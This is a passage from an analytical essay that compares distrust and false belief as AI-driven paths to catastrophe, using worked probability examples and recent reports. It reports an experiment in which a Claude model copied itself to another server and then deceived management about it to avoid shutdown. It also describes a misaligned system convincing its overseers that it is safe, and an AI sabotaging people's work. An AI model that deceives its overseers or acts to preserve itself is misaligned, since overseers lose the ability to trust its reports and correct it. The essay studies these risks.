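Suppose over ten years $h$ is 2% and $q$ is 10%, so $R$ is 0.2%. If distrust slows the response and raises $q$ to 15%, $R$ rises to 0.3%. If officials' false belief that a risky technology is safe raises $h$ to 3%, $R$ also rises to 0.3%. If both happen, $R$ rises by 0.25 percentage points to 0.45%, more than the two separate increases combined. Distrust probably affects mostly $q$, while false belief can easily affect either.

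Elizabeth Seger and colleagues built this way of thinking into the idea of epistemic security in their 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They asked whether a society could still make well-informed decisions in a crisis, when time is short and many people have to act together. The threats they described included the difficulty of telling which sources deserve trust, competition for attention, closed communities, and people who spread falsehoods on purpose or by mistake. The framework therefore covers both distrust and false belief but doesn't by itself rank them.

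In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions over years, until society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario includes both manipulation and the erosion of trust. On this account, distrust could matter a great deal even if nobody could trace a disaster to it.

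That also makes the account hard to test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) places Kasirzadeh's work in a growing literature on gradual AI risks and notes that there is little evidence on how these risks unfold, especially for individuals. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, that individual losses of autonomy could add up until they cross a threshold and harm society more broadly. They call it highly speculative and say methods for measuring the combined effects are lacking.

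*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a version centred on distrust. As people find it harder to tell true from false, they may stop trying, which the survey calls "epistemic learned helplessness". Falling trust then weakens fact-checkers and other verifiers when people need them most. This spiral is possible, but the evidence on ordinary readers doesn't show it so far. The German newspaper readers who learned how bad they were at spotting AI pictures read their newspaper more, and most of the recent rise in news avoidance came before ChatGPT.

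### A true warning that people ignore

Suppose a dam is about to fail. Distrust turns this into a catastrophe only if officials detect the danger in time, many people doubt the warning and stay where they are, and nothing else convinces them to leave before the water arrives.

The weakest step is the one from doubt to inaction. If leaving home saves 50 units in a real flood and wastes 1 in a false alarm, leaving is the better choice whenever the warning has more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being true. A household that is 43% sure should still leave. People can also look at the river or ask a neighbour. A rational household would stay only if its doubt were extreme, or if fake alerts were so common that hardly any warning was real.

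The pathway is more plausible when acting is expensive, or when success depends on how many people take part. Imagine an infection that each patient would pass to three others without protection, and a fully effective vaccine. If 70% of people take it, each case leads to 0.9 new cases, and 100 cases shrink to about 35 after ten rounds of infection. If 60% take it, each case leads to 1.2, and the 100 cases grow to about 620. A loss of trust that looks modest in a survey could therefore decide whether an outbreak dies out. Even the national vaccination rate may be misleading, because people who refuse a vaccine may live near one another, and the infection can spread in their town while the national rate is above the threshold for stopping it.

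Warnings about AI itself may be harder to act on than either example. Heeding one could mean withdrawing a product that millions of people use every day, and people can't check the danger by looking at it, as they can with a river.

### An incident or a treaty breach that somebody denies

Suppose several countries agree to limit the training of very powerful AI systems, and one of them secretly breaks the limit. A whistleblower leaks a video and computer logs, and that country's government calls them AI fabrications. The denial succeeds only if the other countries can't confirm the leak from other evidence and are unwilling to act without confirmation.

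The weakest assumption is that the other governments would have no evidence besides the leak. If they thought a breach 5% likely and the leak has a likelihood ratio of 3, their confidence rises only to 14%. If satellite pictures of a data centre and records of chip purchases each add an independent ratio of 5, the combined evidence raises it to 80%. A country that signs such a treaty would presumably want inspectors, electricity records and other evidence much harder to fake than a video.

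An accident inside a company is a harder case, because most of the evidence may belong to the company. Bengio and colleagues describe a general imbalance in which developers know about safety problems and internal test results that outsiders can't see. The AI system's own account may also be unreliable. In one experiment they reproduce, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 model to defend its goal at all costs. When asked, in messages that seemed to come from management, how a copy of it had ended up on another server, it replied that it wasn't entirely sure. In its private reasoning, it had considered that admitting what it did might lead management to find another way to shut it down.

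That example fits the distrust thesis badly, because managers who believed the answer would have been deceived, and more suspicion would have helped them. Distrust does the damage only when people who could act on a true report reject it. Some governments might also only pretend to doubt it. An ally that would rather not impose sanctions can use a denial as an excuse without believing it, and then neither better evidence nor more trust would change much.

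Making denial too difficult is also dangerous. If a treaty required countries to respond to any leaked recording, a forger could start an international crisis with a fake one. Inspections would help with both problems, because they can confirm a true accusation and clear a country of a false one.

### Retreat into closed groups, or to one trusted AI

In one argument that AI safety researchers have discussed since 2021, people begin to fear, as AI becomes better at changing minds, that a rival group's AI will manipulate them or their children. They respond by accepting only material that their own group approves. Each group then passes on its beliefs with fewer changes, and the groups that work hardest to spread and protect their beliefs gain members. Eventually, groups can't correct their own mistakes or cooperate on a shared danger.

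How faithfully groups pass on beliefs makes a large difference over time. If 80% of children keep their parents' ideology, about a third of families still hold it after five generations. If AI tutors and filters raised the share to 98%, about 90% would. Such a society could stay wrong for a very long time about something important, including how to manage AI.

This pathway isn't clearly a harm of distrust. People close themselves off from outside evidence, as the thesis predicts, but they do so because persuasion works, or because they think it does. Exaggerated warnings about persuasion could have the same effect as powerful AI if people believed them. Anyone who counts the result as a harm of distrust should also count persuasion among its causes.

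The weakest step in the argument is the one from fear to near-total isolation. People in the eight-week trial kept using the secretly biased assistant, though its persuasion was too weak to give them much reason to be afraid. Isolation would also take years to develop, and by then much more capable AI might pose a more direct danger.

A frightened person might rely on one AI system to filter all other information, rather than join a closed group. This is a reasonable defence if the system is truthful and its owner stays honest. But whoever controls the filter can shape what its users believe about everything, including whether the filter is reliable, so distrust can lead to false belief.

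### Errors by a few people, or by nearly everyone at once

Deception can cause a catastrophe without misleading the public. To start a war or release a dangerous AI system, a deceiver has to reach only the few people who can order it, persuade them, and get them to act before a colleague objects.

Laboratory evidence that AI can cause errors in serious work is limited but worrying. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 108 people, with money at stake, worked on realistic tasks involving documents of about 40,000 words. An AI trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour. The experiment had no human saboteur for comparison, and the participants weren't ministers or generals with staff to check their work. Still, a busy official reading a long briefing with an AI assistant is in a fairly similar position.

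The pathway is weakest where a second person has to approve the decision. If a deceiver has a 1% chance of convincing any one official and tries 100 of them, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If each order needs approval from two officials who must be fooled separately, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 1%. This protection mostly disappears if both officials ask the same AI system for advice and it gives them the same wrong answer.

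A widely trusted system could also be wrong without anyone intending it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to take on the work of scientists, journalists and archivists with less and less human input. They worry that people will lose the skills to check this work, that human review of it will become obsolete, and that shared knowledge will slowly drift from human standards of evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

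False beliefs from an AI system can end in catastrophe only if people trust the system enough to stop checking it, it is wrong about something vital, and nobody notices in time. For everyday errors, the last condition is the least likely to hold, since a traveller soon learns that a train time was wrong. It is much more likely to hold when the question is whether a new pathogen will spread or a new AI system is safe. A long record of good answers about trains would also make people more inclined to believe a bad answer about the pathogen.

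Population averages are weak evidence about either pathway. A chatbot that moves 100 officials by 1 point each has the same average effect as one that moves a single official by 100 points and the rest not at all, but only an official who has completely changed sides is likely to sign the order. Average accuracy can also improve while the risk of catastrophe grows. Suppose 101 public agencies each rely on their own expert, and each expert is wrong about a new danger 10% of the time, independently of the others. There is almost no chance that most of the agencies are wrong at once. If they all switch to one AI system that is wrong 1% of the time, each agency makes fewer errors, but there is now a 1% chance that all of them are wrong at once.

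Human experts share some of their mistakes, so relying on several of them was never as safe as it would be if their errors were independent. Buying from several AI companies may not make errors independent either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

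AI safety researchers are especially concerned about a case that combines both pathways, in which a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) convinces its overseers that it is safe. The overseers are few, and they may well rely on other AI systems to check it. They are too trusting, and rejecting a warning as fake would be only one of many ways they could go wrong.

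### How recent assessments rank the dangers

Most of the recent assessments give false belief and overreliance more prominence than distrust. In June 2026, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, named three primary mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well:

- persuasion and manipulation, whether deliberate or not
- cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves
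- feedback loops among people and AI systems, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

Generalized distrust is not one of the three mechanisms, but the authors list only the primary ones, so the omission doesn't mean they consider distrust harmless. They say that feedback loops have already made ideas more uniform and might later split society into fragments resembling the closed groups of the 2021 argument. They also think the three mechanisms amplify one another and, as in the risk-factor view, that humanity's ability to handle other risks may depend on how well its institutions withstand these mechanisms.

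The paper's 30 authors include Seger, Kasirzadeh and several researchers who ran the leading persuasion experiments, such as Kobi Hackenburg, Thomas Costello and David Rand. The ranking carries weight because these researchers know the evidence on persuasion better than almost anyone. But they may also be inclined to rank their own subject first, and persuasion is much easier to study in an experiment than a slow loss of trust.

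Bengio and colleagues give distrust even less space in the *International AI Safety Report*. In discussing manipulation, they spend one sentence on how manipulative content could erode public trust in information systems, then focus on how well AI persuades people and who misuses it. They concluded that such misuse was real but not yet widespread, partly because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. They also expected people to be harder to persuade outside the laboratory, where changing a belief has consequences. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it doesn't include later experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters.

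This emphasis partly reflects the report's scope. It covers risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, but a person can spread doubt with an ordinary image generator or by calling a real video fake. The report is therefore better evidence of which frontier risks have been studied than of whether distrust is the larger harm. Its chapter on resilience lists public education about the capabilities of AI-generated content as a possible defence, but says there is little concrete evidence of how well most such defences work against AI. In several experiments, general warnings of this kind lowered belief in true information, a side effect that a model of catastrophic risk should include.

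*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, comes closer to the distrust thesis. It treats government as a loop in which institutions take in information from the public, process it and report back. It describes seven ways AI could break this loop. One is an "epistemic flood", in which plausible material becomes much easier to produce than to verify. Another is a flood of AI-written submissions that overwhelms the officials who have to read them.

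Their example of public consultations shows how doubt could weaken government without any fakes. Suppose an agency verifies that every letter it receives comes from a real citizen. Officials have long taken a detailed, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Once anyone can get such a letter from a chatbot in seconds, it is weak evidence of either, and officials have less reason to take it seriously. In Fallis's terms, the letter's likelihood ratio has fallen. A resident who has spent weeks documenting a real danger at a chemical plant may then get no more attention than thousands of people who used a chatbot.

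Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this kind of overload would continue even if every AI system were perfectly aligned, because it results from cost and scale. They add that if AI weakens the institutions that govern it, society loses some of its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks. But most of the seven failures they describe concern other problems, such as hardened beliefs, opaque decisions and concentrated power, so the draft supports treating distrust as one contributor among several.

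### When distrust of AI is useful

If the main danger is a trusted system that is wrong, some distrust is a safeguard. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, of which 10 are dangerous, and that checking a recommendation always reveals the danger. An operator who checks 5% at random will catch an average of 0.5 dangerous recommendations and miss 9.5. An operator who checks half at random will catch an average of five, but must make 500 checks. If a single missed error could kill thousands of people, those checks are well worth making.

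Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People with more favourable views of AI corrected fewer of the errors, and everyone corrected fewer when doing so took extra effort. The first result fits the conspiracy experiments, in which people who trusted AI less were less swayed by its falsehoods. Knowing a lot about AI seems to protect people less than suspicion does, since in other research that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who knew AI well or used it often were just as likely to be deceived.

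This protective doubt is narrow, since a person can doubt a chatbot while trusting a good newspaper or a public health agency. The case for it is therefore compatible with the view that *generalized* distrust is dangerous, but it counts against the idea that any fall in trust is a loss. Suspicion of AI can also lead to deaths if the system is right. An AI monitor might spot the first signs of an epidemic weeks before doctors do, and officials who have learned to ignore such systems would fail to act on the warning.

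### Indicators that would separate the two threat models

Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data, so researchers would have to study drills, smaller incidents and near-disasters. Measurements are most useful where the two threat models predict different results.

| What to measure | Result expected if distrust is the main danger | Result expected if false belief is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
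| Responses to true and fake alerts in emergency drills | Few people act on either | Many people act on both |
| Reviews of near-disasters | Officials had an accurate warning and rejected it | Officials were confident of something untrue |
| Handling of AI incident reports that proved genuine | Delay because recipients suspected a fabrication | Delay because recipients believed a false reassurance |
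| Officials' use of AI advice that contains planted errors | They reject much of the correct advice | They accept most of the errors |
| Changes in the sources people use | They drop good and bad sources alike | They move towards sources that a persuader recommends |

Organizations could start with the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues mention, in which an employer plants errors in an AI's advice to test whether staff depend on it too heavily. The drills should also include correct advice and urgent true warnings, to identify staff who reject everything the AI says.

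Reviews of near-disasters would be more realistic but would take longer to give an answer. Finding 12 cases of rejected warnings and 8 of confident error would be only weak evidence that distrust is the more common cause. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least that uneven would turn up in about half of all sets of 20 cases. Investigators would need many more cases and would have to agree in advance on how to classify them, since an official who rejects a true warning often does so because of a false belief.

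Governments should also track how many critical institutions depend on the same AI model, and how often independent systems or experts disagree with it. If dependence grows while disagreement disappears, the risk of a shared error may be rising even if surveys show high trust and accurate answers. Officials needing more time and evidence to accept reports that turn out to be true would be a better early sign of distrust than a fall in average trust.
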